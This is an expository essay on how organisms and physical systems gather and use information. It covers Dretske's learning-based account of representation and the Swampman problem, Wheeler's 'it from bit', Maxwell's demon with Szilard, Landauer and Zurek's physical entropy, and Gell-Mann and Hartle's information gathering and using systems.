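Dretske's verdict on machines seems to leave room for machines that learn. But according to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because it would have to be a product of learning and nothing artificial could be. Butlin finds this surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* mentions artificial networks that learn. He also argues that even a trained image classifier meets Dretske's conditions for agency, though it doesn't seem to be an agent.

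The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why the connection between C and M has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. As Ganson explains it, Dretske's reason is that information plays no part in producing or controlling inherited responses. Some frogs are so poisonous that a predator would die before it could learn to avoid them, so natural selection has to provide the aversion to their bright colours. Suppose some of these predators become isolated where the only brightly coloured frogs are harmless mimics. The colours no longer carry information about poison, but the predators still retreat. Dretske concludes that the predators were always responding to the colours and not to the information they carried. A learned response, by contrast, usually fades when the signal stops predicting the result. He says we find information itself "being put to work in the production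 and control of behavior" only in cases of learning.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because learned and inherited responses may both outlast the correlations that produced them. Ganson mentions that habits can persist after the rewards stop. Similarly, if Dretske's bird always turns away from monarchs, it will never find out that they have started to taste good. Inherited responses can also change when a correlation breaks down, though this takes generations. Predators that avoid good food may leave fewer offspring, and the aversion may gradually disappear.

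Unlike natural selection, learning changes the individual. Natural selection can explain why a population consists of plants that change colour in summer, but the bird itself once ate monarchs and now avoids them, and what C indicated helps explain this change. This does seem relevant to whether an individual acts for its own reasons. Butlin similarly suggests that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into its original design. But this reply won't satisfy someone who sees no reason why an animal can't inherit its reasons. A newborn animal that flees from a predator seems to do so for the sake of its safety, yet Dretske has to say that it isn't yet acting for a reason.

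The bacterium that steers towards sugar seems to be in the same position as the plant. Its record of recent concentrations changes from second to second, but it inherited the mechanism by which its receptors suppress tumbling. So on Dretske's view, the information in the receptors doesn't guide the cell the way information guides the bird. But his verdicts on particular organisms depend partly on biology. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, dispute the view that plants and bacteria can respond only in a hardwired, inflexible way. If some plants do learn, they might count as agents by Dretske's test.

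Ganson argues that information has a role even in inflexible responses, where it helps explain how often they succeed rather than why they occur. Suppose nine in ten of the brightly coloured frogs around a predator are poisonous. If it retreats from all of them, about nine in ten of its retreats protect it. If harmless mimics become more common until they make up half of these frogs, only half of its retreats protect it, although it behaves exactly as before. The success rate falls because the colour now carries less information about which frogs are poisonous. Dretske could accept this, since he was asking why the predator retreats. Which explanation matters more depends on whether using information requires that the information helped to produce the behaviour, or only that the behaviour needs it to succeed.

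### Whether content causes anything

Ludwig argues that even in cases of learning, content doesn't explain behaviour in the way Dretske wanted. C acquires the function of indicating monarchs only once it has come to cause the bird to turn away, so the function can't be why C came to cause this. C came to do so because it already indicated monarchs, at a time when it had no such function and so represented nothing.

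The problem is clearer if we replace "represents" with Dretske's definition. We want to say that C makes the bird turn away because C represents a monarch. On Dretske's account, this means that C makes the bird turn away because C causes some movement or other, and does so because it indicated monarchs. But the fact that C causes some movement doesn't explain why it causes this one. One could reply that when we mention what C represents, we indirectly refer to the earlier correlation between C and monarchs, which does explain the movement. Ludwig answers that it would then be puzzling why we mention representation at all, instead of just the correlation.

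Dretske responded to the general worry in *Mental Causation* (1999). He accepted that what a state means depends on things outside it, and that what it causes depends on its internal properties. Together, these claims seem to imply that meaning makes no difference to behaviour. Dretske argued that this follows only if the reasons that explain behaviour must also cause it, and he denied that they must. In *It Is What You Think* (1997), Lalor thinks philosophers should never have conceded so much. A state might have had the same effects without its meaning, but Lalor thinks this is no good reason to conclude that the meaning has no influence.

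Dretske's reply is unlikely to satisfy Ludwig, who thinks the aim should be to show that reasons are causally relevant to behaviour. But using information may require only that a correlation help explain the behaviour. The correlation between C and foul-tasting butterflies does help explain why the bird turns away, whether or not C's content explains anything further. Oddly, this means that if the bird moves to a place with only viceroys, its behaviour is still explained by a correlation that held in its old home but doesn't hold there.

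Ludwig also objects that most beliefs have no single movement to explain. Someone who believes they have been insulted may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. The simple model of learning connects one internal state to one kind of movement, so it can't explain the many other things the state might later cause. Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a more flexible role, in which its effects depend on the other states present. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could select a state for such a role. The role would have to depend on what the state indicates in the outside world, but whether something works as a reward depends on its immediate effect on the animal. This objection seems strong for human beliefs, but it does less harm to Dretske's account of a bird that has learned to avoid one kind of food.

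### A duplicate without a history

Because Dretske's account makes beliefs depend on a creature's past, it implies that two physically identical creatures could differ in whether they have beliefs. Ludwig asks the reader to imagine discovering that someone, perhaps oneself, has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain this person's actions by their reasons, without first finding out how they had learned anything. On Dretske's account we would be wrong to do so, because the person has had hardly any time to learn.

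The best-known example of this kind is Swampman, an exact physical double of a person that forms by accident. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) quotes two philosophers who deny that such a double would think. Donald Davidson wrote in 1987 that his double couldn't recognise his friends, since it had never met them. Millikan herself wrote in 1984 that a double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. Dretske requires a history of learning, which the double also lacks.

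Dretske defended this conclusion in 1996 with a thought experiment in which a whirlwind happens to assemble an exact copy of his Toyota, including its fuel gauge. He says the needle on the copy's gauge doesn't represent the amount of fuel in the tank, because nothing has given it the function of doing so.

The comparison helps but doesn't settle the question, because a gauge can carry information without having a function. If the needle moves with the fuel, a driver could still learn from it how much is left. Swampman's internal states would likewise carry information about oncoming cars, and he would get out of their way as reliably as the original person. Dretske has to say that information doesn't explain why Swampman moves, because his connections formed by accident and not because of what any of his states indicated. Many people will find it easier to believe that Swampman uses information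 than that he needs a history first. If Dretske is right, though, a complete physical description of the present moment wouldn't be enough to identify agents.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, proposes a compromise. He still requires that the structures that have content persist for a causal reason of the kind that gives things functions. But he thinks Swampman's states would soon meet this requirement, so Swampman would not be without thoughts for long. Dretske can also allow a duplicate to acquire beliefs by learning, but it may have no occasion to learn what it already seems to know. A duplicate of the experienced bird would avoid monarchs from the start, so it might never eat one and learn how monarchs taste.

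## John Wheeler on observers who gather information and make meaning

In Dretske's example, the butterfly is a monarch whether or not the bird sees it, so the bird's internal state carries information about something that was already true. Wheeler thought quantum physics rules this out for things as small as electrons and photons. In two papers of the late 1980s, he argued that observers who measure such things get answers that did not exist before they asked, and he suggested that everything physical arises from such answers.

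### Twenty questions without a word

In the ordinary game of twenty questions, one player leaves the room while the others agree on a word, then returns and tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Wheeler (1988), in *World as system self-synthesized by quantum networking*, describes a surprise version in which the others secretly agree not to choose a word. Each of them may answer yes or no at will, but anyone the player challenges must be able to produce a word that fits that answer and all the earlier ones. The game still ends with a word, which depends on the questions, their order, and how the others chose to answer.

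In the ordinary game, the others choose a word beforehand and give answers correlated with it, so the player gradually copies the word. In the surprise version, there is no earlier word for the answers to be correlated with. The player still gathers information, since each answer rules out some words, but doesn't copy that information from anywhere.

Wheeler thinks that measuring an electron is like this. The devices for measuring its position and its momentum cannot operate in the same region at the same time, so the experimenter has to choose between them. Wheeler says we have no right to attribute either property to the electron until one of the devices has given a result. He contrasts this with the statistician R. A. Fisher's work on telling one population from another. Wheeler calls Fisher a pure observer, because asking about people's eye colour doesn't prevent anyone from asking about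 their height. He calls the quantum experimenter an observer-participant, because the choice of what to measure helps determine what there is to find.

Standard quantum theory supports much of this. Measuring a system generally changes its state, and *Critical review of prevailing explanations for the emergence of classicality in cosmology* (2020) concludes that quantum measurements don't simply reveal features that were already there. But some measurements have predictable results. A photon that has just passed through a vertical polariser will also pass through a second vertical one, and that result was fixed before the second measurement. The analogy also depends on how one interprets the theory. In David Bohm's 1952 interpretation, particles always have definite positions, and measuring a particle's position reveals where it already was.

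### From a registration to a bit

In his 1989 paper, Wheeler argues from single measurements to the whole world in four steps. First, a device registers something irreversibly. Second, this yields bits. Third, observer-participants communicate and use the bits to establish meaning. Fourth, over all of time, there are enough observer-participants, bits and exchanges to build what we call existence.

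Wheeler took his account of registration from Niels Bohr, under whom he had worked in Copenhagen. Bohr held that a quantum phenomenon is completed only by "an irreversible act of amplification". For example, one particle can set off a flood of electrons in a Geiger counter or blacken a whole grain of photographic emulsion. Wheeler admits that nobody has a fully general definition of "irreversible".

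Wheeler's main example is an experiment in which twenty-four photons a day reach a half-silvered mirror, which on average lets half of them through and reflects the rest. The two routes cross further on, and each leads to its own counter, so each counter clicks about twelve times a day. The experimenter can put a second half-silvered mirror at the crossing. If it is well positioned, the waves from the two routes cancel on their way to one counter and reinforce each other on their way to the other, which registers all twenty-four photons.

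The experimenter can postpone this choice until a photon has almost reached the crossing. By 1988, three laboratories had confirmed that the delay doesn't change the results. Wheeler concludes that we shouldn't say the photon had taken one route, or both, before the choice. He compares the photon to a "great smoky dragon" whose tail is sharply defined where the photon enters, and whose mouth is sharply defined where it bites the counter, with only smoke in between.

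A counter either clicks during a given second or doesn't, which is what Wheeler means by a bit. He applies the idea even to things that don't seem to involve yes-or-no answers, such as a magnetic field. Physicists can measure a magnetic field between two beams of electrons by how far it shifts the pattern in which the electrons arrive at a set of counters. That pattern consists entirely of arrivals and non-arrivals. Wheeler says that the field gets its meaning, and even its existence, from these yes-or-no registrations, which is what he means by "it from bit".

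These bits aren't always bits in Shannon's sense. With the second mirror in place, we know in advance which counter will register the photon, so the click removes no uncertainty. Jaeger (2023), in *On Wheeler's Quantum Circuit*, similarly notes that measuring a photon's polarisation yields at most one bit, depending on how the photon was prepared. Wheeler ends his 1989 paper by celebrating the lack of a clear definition of "bit".

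### Using bits to establish meaning

Wheeler thought a registration isn't enough unless somebody uses it. Jaeger quotes his example of a crystal of zinc sulphide on the far side of the Moon. A proton from space hits the crystal, which gives off ten million photons. This is a clear case of amplification, but the light spreads out into space and nobody uses it. Wheeler thought such an event has no special status, because any amplification might later be undone unless someone has used it to establish meaning.

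An observer-participant has to help establish meaning as well as operate a device. Wheeler borrows his account of meaning from the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal, who called meaning "the joint product of all the evidence" available to those who communicate. On this view, people arrive at meaning together, rather than one person encoding it in a signal for another to decode.

Wheeler gives the example of an investigator who slices open a rock and photographs the evidence that a heavy atomic nucleus struck it a billion years ago. Before the investigator can tell anyone, an asteroid destroys the laboratory, the records, the rocks and the investigator. Wheeler says the finding contributed nothing to meaning, or at least nothing then, and that it is hard to imagine a later inquiry that could recover the evidence. By contrast, a tree that falls in a forest when nobody is there leaves so much evidence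 that a competent team could establish what happened, and their findings would contribute to meaning.

Dretske would say instead that the track in the rock had carried information about the nucleus for a billion years, and that the investigator knew a nucleus had struck when the track caused that belief. For Wheeler, the investigator also needed other people, because a lone observer might be sleepwalking or self-deceived, so a claim to have measured something "falls flat" until others can check it.

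This seems a good reason to distrust unchecked results, but not to deny that a solitary observer can use information. Suppose the photograph had led the investigator to cut the next rock at a different angle, an hour before the asteroid struck. The information would have guided the investigator's work, even though nobody else ever heard of it. Likewise, the bacterium can use what its receptors register to steer towards sugar without reporting it.

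Føllesdal's principle also concerned only the meaning of words. Lindstrom and Rabinowicz (1987) report lectures in which he discussed the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that people learn language from information available to everyone around them. If Quine is right, shared evidence may well limit what words can mean. But it doesn't follow that whether a nucleus struck a rock depends on shared evidence, and Wheeler gives no separate argument for extending the principle from words to events.

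Wheeler's account depends on communication, but he tried to keep consciousness out of it because we know almost nothing about consciousness. He asks whether an ant's questions and answers would contribute to meaning if people learned to communicate with ants, and leaves the question open. He also thought that computers were beginning to blur the line between the conscious and the unconscious, and that we might have to widen what we mean by "who". In the 1988 paper he rejects the view that only the self is real, arguing that every word and thought we have comes from belonging to a community.

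Wheeler didn't always hold this position. Jaeger quotes a paper Wheeler wrote for a 1974 conference, which says that a registration is guaranteed to be indelible only once it has entered an observer's consciousness. By 1998 he had changed his mind, and wrote that a measurement requires no life and that even a piece of mica can register an event if it preserves a record. On that later view, the measurement was complete long before anyone sliced the mica open.

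### Whether bits could build a world

Wheeler's papers make a modest claim and a much stronger one. The modest claim is that an observer gets information by using a physical device to ask a question, and can then use the answer. Flack's reading of Wheeler in *And It Is All One to Me* connects this with behaviour: once an observer-participant has the answer to a yes-or-no question, it is less uncertain and can allocate its investments more efficiently. All of this is compatible with the world having existed long before anyone asked about it. The stronger claim is that the world consists of acts of asking, answering and communicating.

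The strong claim describes a loop that Wheeler called the meaning circuit. Physics gives rise to chemistry and life, and so to creatures that communicate. These creatures ask questions with their devices and establish meaning from the answers, which in turn give rise to the fields and particles of physics. Wheeler preferred a loop because he saw only two alternatives, an endless series of deeper foundations or a foundation that nobody could explain. But Jaeger asks how the first bit could have arisen if nothing physical yet existed to carry it.

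The obvious objection is that the early universe contained no observers. *Notwithstanding Bohr, the Reasons for QBism* (2017) credits Stephen Brush with naming this "Wheeler's dilemma". In 1989 Wheeler quoted the physicist James Hartle's version, that a theory of the early universe can't take measurement and observation as fundamental when neither existed. *The Impact of Cosmology on Quantum Mechanics* (2019) asks whether we are supposed to believe that quantum mechanics didn't apply until observers evolved, some ten billion years after the big bang.

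Wheeler answered that the past exists only in the records of the present. For example, a photon from a quasar four billion light years away might pass a galaxy whose gravity can bend light round either side. How astronomers arrange their telescope tonight determines whether they register the photon as having gone round one side or both. Wheeler therefore argued that observers can help establish what happened without being present at the time.

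He also estimated, from the entropy of the radiation left over from the big bang, that a universe would need about 8 × 10⁸⁸ bits. Observers have elicited far fewer so far, but Wheeler thought it parochial to count only those who have lived up to now. Life has billions of years to spread, and future observers would help to build the past as well as their own present. He required that the number of bits needed match the number that observers could ever obtain, and said that this prediction exposed his idea to refutation more clearly than any other. No one could test it yet, because he had no way to calculate how many bits future observers would obtain.

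Delayed-choice experiments give this answer less support than Wheeler suggests. Kam and Wong (2026), in *Conditioning on the Future*, consider a variant of the mirror experiment in which a device records each photon's route before the experimenter decides about the second mirror. The probabilities of the possible combinations are:

| Route recorded earlier | Mirror in, counter A | Mirror in, counter B | Mirror out, counter A | Mirror out, counter B |
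|---|---|---|---|---|
| First route | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second route | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The choice changes how the routes are correlated with the counters. But the probability that the device recorded the first route is 1/4 + 1/4 with the mirror in and 1/2 + 0 with it out, which is one half either way. Kam and Wong prove that this holds in general. If p(m, f) is the probability of an earlier result m together with a later result f, then

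Σ_f p(m, f) = p(m),

whatever the experimenter decides to measure later. A later choice can sort the earlier results into different groups, but can't change how often each of them occurred. In Wheeler's original experiment nothing records the route, so there is no earlier result to change.

Wheeler would have accepted this. When the physicist N. G. van Kampen asked him in 1989 whether the observer influences the object, he replied that the observer doesn't influence the past, but decides which of the object's features they can make a clear statement about. That reply fits the modest claim. To apply his view to the early universe, though, Wheeler needs the past to be nothing more than what observers can say about it, which the experiments don't show.

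Jaeger similarly objects that a measurement can make a photon's polarisation definite but doesn't bring the photon into existence, let alone the quasar it came from. When a telescope first finds a distant quasar, we gain evidence about the quasar but don't change it. Jaeger also cites the physicist Rolf Landauer, who admired the meaning circuit but disagreed with Wheeler's emphasis on human questioners. Landauer pointed out that a system's environment continually acts on it and so makes measurements, with no need for intelligent beings.

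Hartle, who knew Wheeler well and was his nephew by marriage, recalls in *Recollections of John Wheeler* (2022) that they were "miles apart". In Wheeler's later vision observers produce the universe, while in Hartle's version of quantum mechanics the universe produces observers. Hartle's example is a uranium nucleus that decays deep underground and leaves tracks in a piece of mica. The tracks record the decay whether or not anyone ever sees them, and Hartle doubts that such events had much to do with creating the universe. Under Wheeler's 1998 position, the mica counts as a registration, but communicating observers then have a much smaller role.

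Physicists have since brought observers back into the physics of the whole universe for more technical reasons. *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026) discusses de Sitter space, a kind of expanding universe where physicists can define a non-trivial set of measurable quantities for a region only if they add an observer to the model. This observer is an additional quantum system that doesn't have to communicate or establish meaning. Physicists haven't agreed on what it represents.

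In *What are the Realities?*, Hartle (2021) says that he discussed these ideas with Wheeler many times but "could never see a concrete way of realizing them". He thought one part of Wheeler's vision could survive. A physical system that gathers and uses information may build a model of its surroundings, partly from its own measurements. Hartle uses "reality" to mean the features of this model that the system can rely on when deciding what to do. In this sense observations help to make realities, but each reality belongs to a particular system inside a universe that existed before that system did.

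## Information gathering and using systems in physics

Wheeler thought that observers help bring the world about. Other physicists treated the observer as a physical object, with a memory that it has to fill and clear like any other machine. They call such an object an information gathering and using system, or IGUS. The idea comes from two lines of work in the late 1980s. One concerned whether an intelligent enough being could turn heat into work with no other effect, and the other was an attempt to apply quantum mechanics to a universe that nobody can observe from outside.

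### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In an 1867 letter, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that could see and handle single molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* describes the standard version. A wall with a tiny hole divides a container of gas, and the being works a frictionless shutter over the hole. It lets fast molecules pass to the left and slow ones to the right, so the left side heats up, the right side cools, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. The being, now called Maxwell's demon, seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. Under one version of that law, no repeatable process can turn heat from a single source entirely into work with no other effect.

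In 1914 Marian Smoluchowski argued that an unintelligent demon would fail. He considered a trapdoor held shut by a weak spring, which molecules could push open from one side only. Their collisions heat the spring until the trapdoor flaps at random and lets molecules through as easily in one direction as in the other. But he allowed that such a device might work if intelligent beings operated it.

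Leo Szilard examined that exception in 1929, using a box that contains one molecule and stays at a fixed temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and finds out which half the molecule is in. It then attaches a weight to the partition so that the weight rises as the molecule pushes the partition towards the empty end. A single molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As the molecule's space grows from half the box to the whole volume V, it does work

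W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The demon then removes the partition, so the molecule can move through the whole box again, and the cycle can apparently repeat forever.

The demon needs one bit of information because the weight has to go on the correct side. If it chose a side at random, it would gain no work on average. The work therefore depends on a correlation between the molecule and something in the demon, and Szilard calculated the minimum entropy that establishing this correlation must produce on average.

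### The cost of clearing a memory

Szilard thought the measurement itself must produce enough entropy to cancel the gain. As *The Physics of Maxwell's demon and information* (2007) points out, he saw that the demon's memory was important but didn't explain how it protects the second law.

In a 1961 study of computers, Rolf Landauer, who later disagreed with Wheeler about the need for human questioners, examined logical operations that lose information about their inputs. If an AND gate gives 0, for example, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. The simplest operation of this kind is resetting a bit, which produces 0 whatever the bit was before.

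Szilard's box can serve as a one-bit memory, with the molecule on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To reset it to 0, one takes out the partition, puts it back at the far right end and pushes it to the middle, which confines the molecule to the left. Pushing against the molecule's pressure takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which ends up as heat in the surroundings. Removing the partition, waiting, and dropping it back in the middle would destroy the old bit without any work, but it would leave a random bit rather than a 0.

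Charles Bennett argued in 1982 that a measurement, unlike a reset, need not generate any heat, because it can copy a bit into a blank memory in reversible steps. So the demon can learn which side the molecule is on without generating heat. But once it has raised the weight, its memory still contains "left" or "right", which no longer gives it any information about the molecule. To reset the memory and start again, the demon must use at least the kT ln 2 of work it has just gained.

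### Zurek's physical entropy

Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, rewrote this argument from the demon's point of view. His IGUS makes measurements, processes the results as a general-purpose computer would, and acts to get as much work as it can from the engine it controls. An outsider would average over all the results the demon might get, whereas the demon has one particular result and needs to calculate how much work that result lets it extract.

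Shannon's entropy, H, isn't enough to describe Maxwell's demon, because it measures only what the demon still doesn't know. If the demon had measured everything, H would be zero, and the calculation would leave out its memory. Zurek also thought that H leaves out part of what we mean by disorder. A smashed glass is more disordered than a whole one, even if we know just as much about it.

He therefore added a second quantity, K, the algorithmic randomness of the data. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print the data and stop. The string 01010101010101010101 has a short description, "01 ten times", while 10011010010110110010 has no obvious one. The binary digits of √2 look random, but a short program produces them. Most strings, however, are random in the sense that no program much shorter than the string produces them. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰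 programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be shortened by more than ten bits.

Physical entropy is the sum of the two:

S = H + K,

where H is the information the demon still lacks, given its data, and K is the length of the shortest record of those data. Zurek argues that the net work from any change is at most

W = kT ln 2 × [(H + K after the change) − (H + K before it)].

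The change in H gives the work gained by letting the gas expand, and the change in K gives the work needed to update the memory.

The minimum heat the demon must release to erase a record depends on the length of the record's shortest version, because the demon can compress the record first. Suppose it knows a short program that prints a long record it holds. It runs the program to make a second copy of the record, uses this copy to cancel the original, and then runs the program backwards, which turns the copy back into the program. Every step is reversible, so none of them has to release a minimum amount of heat. The demon then has only the short program to erase.

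In Szilard's engine, the demon's uncertainty about which side the molecule is on, H, is one bit before the demon looks. Looking reduces H to zero but adds one bit to the demon's record, so the sum of the two, S, stays the same. The gas then does kT ln 2 of work as it expands, but clearing the record takes the same amount of work, so a full cycle produces no net work.

The same rules give a different result for a gas of 1,000 particles, each equally likely to be in either half of a box. Before the demon looks, it lacks 1,000 bits about which side they are on. If it finds them scattered, a list of their sides takes 1,000 bits and almost certainly can't be shortened much. But if it finds them all on the left, the record needs only the number of particles and the instruction "all on the left". The number takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the instruction takes a constant number of bits,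 c, that depends on the demon's computer.

| What the demon finds | H before looking | H after looking | K after looking | Most net work, in units of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particle, on either side | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 particles, scattered | 1,000 | 0 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
| 1,000 particles, all on the left | 1,000 | 0 | about 10 + c | about 990 − c |

The last row doesn't break the second law, because a gas left to itself is hardly ever in that state. The probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰¹. Zurek shows that the work, averaged over all possible measurement results, is proportional to the mutual information between the gas and the measurement. He also shows that the average length of the shortest record is almost exactly equal to that mutual information. So when the gas is in equilibrium, the demon can't gain any net work on average.

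### Why the demon can't wait for a lucky state

Since measurements are reversible, a demon might try to complete only the cycles that yield net work and undo its measurement in the others. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Physical Entropy, Measurements, and the Demon of Choice*, Zurek tests this idea on an engine like Szilard's but with the partition off-centre.

Suppose the smaller compartment is an eighth of the box. If the molecule is there, it can expand eightfold and yield log₂ 8 = 3 units of kT ln 2. Clearing the one-bit record uses 1 unit, leaving a net gain of 2. If the molecule is in the larger compartment, the expansion yields only log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 units, for a net loss of 0.81. Because the second result is seven times as likely, a demon that completes every cycle loses about 0.46 units per cycle on average.

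The choosy demon measures, finds the molecule in the larger compartment, and undoes the measurement. Its memory is now blank, but the molecule is still in the larger compartment with the partition in place. The demon's memory determines what it does, and a blank memory makes it measure, so it gets the same result, undoes the measurement again, and repeats this forever. To break this loop, it would have to remove the partition before undoing the measurement. But then the molecule spreads through the box and the record no longer matches its position, so the demon can't undo the measurement and can only erase the record, which takes work.

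The demon could instead store a long run of results and compress them. Seven results in eight are "larger", so the list compresses to about 0.54 bits per result. The average yield is (1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19), which is also about 0.54, so the demon breaks even again.

An IGUS can therefore benefit from what it learns only where regular states occur more often than they would in equilibrium. For instance, someone may have pumped the gas into the left half, although the pumping itself takes work. Zurek remarks that we are fortunate to make our own decisions far from equilibrium. In the 1989 paper he suggests that people usually devise measurements expecting regularities, and that our senses are especially good at finding familiar patterns. A sugar gradient is one such regularity. If the concentration has been rising for the last second or so, it will probably keep rising for the next, and a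 bacterium can exploit this with a very brief record.

The limit of kT ln 2 per bit applies to work drawn from heat at a single temperature, so it does not cap the energy the bacterium can gain from each bit of information. Sugar already contains chemical energy, so a bit that leads the cell to sugar can help it gain far more energy than erasing that bit requires.

Physical entropy depends on the length of the shortest program for a given string, which no general method can find, so a real IGUS will miss patterns and erase more bits than it needed to. Zurek accepts this and suggests that it gives living things a reason to improve how they process information. He also says that ordinary statistical entropy is almost always an excellent approximation, and sees no reason for engineers to replace it. The advantage of his definition is that it applies to a single system with a single set of data.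 It measures how useful information is to something trying to extract work, but doesn't explain how anything comes to have that aim. Kolchinsky and Wolpert make a similar complaint about researchers who supply a system's goal themselves.

### A demon in the laboratory

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, built a demon from a microscope, a high-speed camera and a computer. They pinned a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface at one point, so that collisions with the surrounding water kept turning the pair at random. An electric field created a series of energy dips where the pair tended to rest. In one direction of rotation, each dip was slightly higher than the one before, like the steps of a spiral staircase. Left alone, the pair jumped down more often than up.

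Every 44 milliseconds, the equipment measured the particle's angle. If the particle had wandered into a certain region, the computer reversed the pattern of peaks and dips 1.1 milliseconds later, which usually made the particle settle in the next dip up. Otherwise the computer did nothing. Over repeated cycles, the particle climbed the staircase.

For a demon of this kind the second law becomes

average of (ΔF − W) ≤ kT × I,

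where ΔF is the particle's gain in free energy (the energy it could give back as work), W is the work that the switching does on it, and I is the information from the measurement in natural units, or nats. The particle was in the chosen region in 5.9% of the measurements, so each one yielded 0.22 nats on average, or about 0.32 bits. The average gain beyond the work put in was 0.062 kT per cycle, which is 28% of the limit.

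When the researchers lengthened the delay before switching the field, the particle climbed more slowly, and with long enough delays it went down. The equipment was still taking pictures and switching the field, but the particle had often moved by the time the field switched. This is good evidence that the climb depended on the correlation between the measurement and the particle's position, not on the switching alone.

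Toyabe and colleagues also measured how well the demon used its information, separately from how much it had. They ran the procedure backwards, both with and without a switch, and added up the probabilities that the particle would retrace its path. The sum, γ, would be 2 for perfect control with two possible measurement results, and it approached 1 as longer delays made the measurement useless. In theory, γ also equals the average of e^((ΔF − W)/kT), which is 1 without feedback, and the two quantities agreed over a wide range of delays. So, at least in this simple case, physicists can measure the possession of information and its use separately.

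Alicki (2014), in *Breaking information-thermodynamics link*, denies that information drove the particle. The experimenters had compared switching the field to placing a block behind the particle, which they said takes negligible energy in the ideal case. Alicki answers that keeping a block in place despite random thermal motion requires an energy barrier much higher than kT. Moving the block therefore takes at least several kT of energy, which the generator of the electric field supplied in the experiment. He says the same about Szilard's partition. He also argues that Szilard's engine needs no measurement, because one can design it to produce work whichever side the molecule is on.

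Alicki seems right about the total energy use, and Toyabe and colleagues themselves say that the particle gained energy at the expense of the equipment. But they had already subtracted the work that the switching did on the particle from their figure, and pointing to the generator doesn't explain why the particle stopped climbing when the switching came too late. Alicki allows that a signal from the particle can trigger the mechanism that does the work, but he rejects counting that signal in bits and including it in the energy balance. Someone could agree with him about this and still say that the machine uses information.

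His engine without a measurement is a harder case. If a device produces work whichever way the partition moves, it doesn't need a prior measurement of the molecule's position. But the partition finishes at one end of the box or the other, depending on where the molecule was, so the partition's final position seems to be a record that the device has to clear before the next cycle. This fits Zurek's claim that a demon's record may be implicit in the state of its machinery.

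Alicki also proposes a higher energy requirement for resetting a memory. At ordinary temperatures, his formula gives roughly kT ln(1/ε), where ε is the probability of confusing the memory's two states. For an error rate of one in a hundred, that is about 4.6 kT, compared with Landauer's 0.69 kT. If Alicki is right, a system that depends on reliable records has even more reason to keep them short.

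Later experiments came closer to Szilard's design. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes one that used a single electron in place of the molecule and extracted kT ln 2 of work per bit with a fidelity of 75%.

### Observers in a universe with no outside

Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle needed the IGUS for a different reason. Textbook quantum mechanics gives probabilities for what an outside observer will find, but a theory of the whole universe can't have an outside observer. *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology* (Gell-Mann and Hartle, 2018), first presented in 1989, extends Hugh Everett's 1957 proposal, which included the observer in the system that the theory describes.

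They assign probabilities to histories, which are sequences of events. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow this for every set of histories. When an electron can reach a screen through either of two slits, the probability that it arrives at a given point isn't the sum of the probabilities for the two routes, because the routes interfere. If the electron's route becomes correlated with something else, such as a detector at the slits, the interference disappears and the probabilities add. Physicists call this decoherence. A set of histories must leave out a good deal of detail to decohere, since a set that followed every particle exactly would not.

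Some sets of histories follow only averages of quantities such as energy and momentum over small volumes. These sets can decohere, and their histories approximately obey the laws of classical physics, with occasional interruptions by quantum events. Gell-Mann and Hartle call such a set a quasiclassical domain, and in later work a quasiclassical realm. It includes the everyday world of tables and planets. They say a measurement situation exists wherever something is correlated with a variable in this domain, as the decay of a nucleus is with the tracks it leaves in mica. The theory can therefore describe measurements without mentioning observers.

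Gell-Mann and Hartle describe observers as information gathering and utilizing systems (IGUSes), complex adaptive systems that have evolved to exploit the relative predictability of a quasiclassical domain. An IGUS estimates probabilities very roughly and acts on its predictions in ways that bring it new data. It concentrates on variables that decohere because, according to Gell-Mann and Hartle, it can make predictions only about those.

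Gell-Mann and Hartle (1994), in *Equivalent Sets of Histories and Multiple Quasiclassical Realms*, give a fuller definition of an information gathering and using system (IGUS) as a complex adaptive system. Such a system finds regularities in its incoming data and compresses them into a schema, a kind of model or theory. It combines the schema with further data to predict what will happen and decide what to do. Usually several versions of the schema compete, and how well each one does in the world affects which survive. Their examples of IGUSes are human beings, bacteria and suitably equipped computers.

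Compression therefore matters in both versions of the IGUS, but for different reasons. Zurek's demon compresses the data it already has so that erasing them takes less energy. Gell-Mann and Hartle's IGUS compresses past data to predict future data, which works only if the regularities continue. In both cases the data must contain some pattern, because a record of scattered particles cannot be shortened and a schema could not predict a random stream of data.

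Hartle (2016), in *Why Our Universe Is Comprehensible*, asks what kind of universe could contain such systems. In his example, a frog catching a fly relies on a crude and probably hard-wired version of Newton's laws, and on facts about flies, such as that they tend to live near ponds. These facts come from accidents of evolution whose effects have spread, and nobody could derive them from physics with any confidence. An IGUS needs regularities to exploit, but its evolution also requires some randomness and surroundings complex enough to offer different ways of surviving. The early universe was regular, uniform to about one part in 100,000, but it was too featureless for anything to benefit from predicting it. The late universe will be cold and nearly empty, so only the period in between suits an IGUS.

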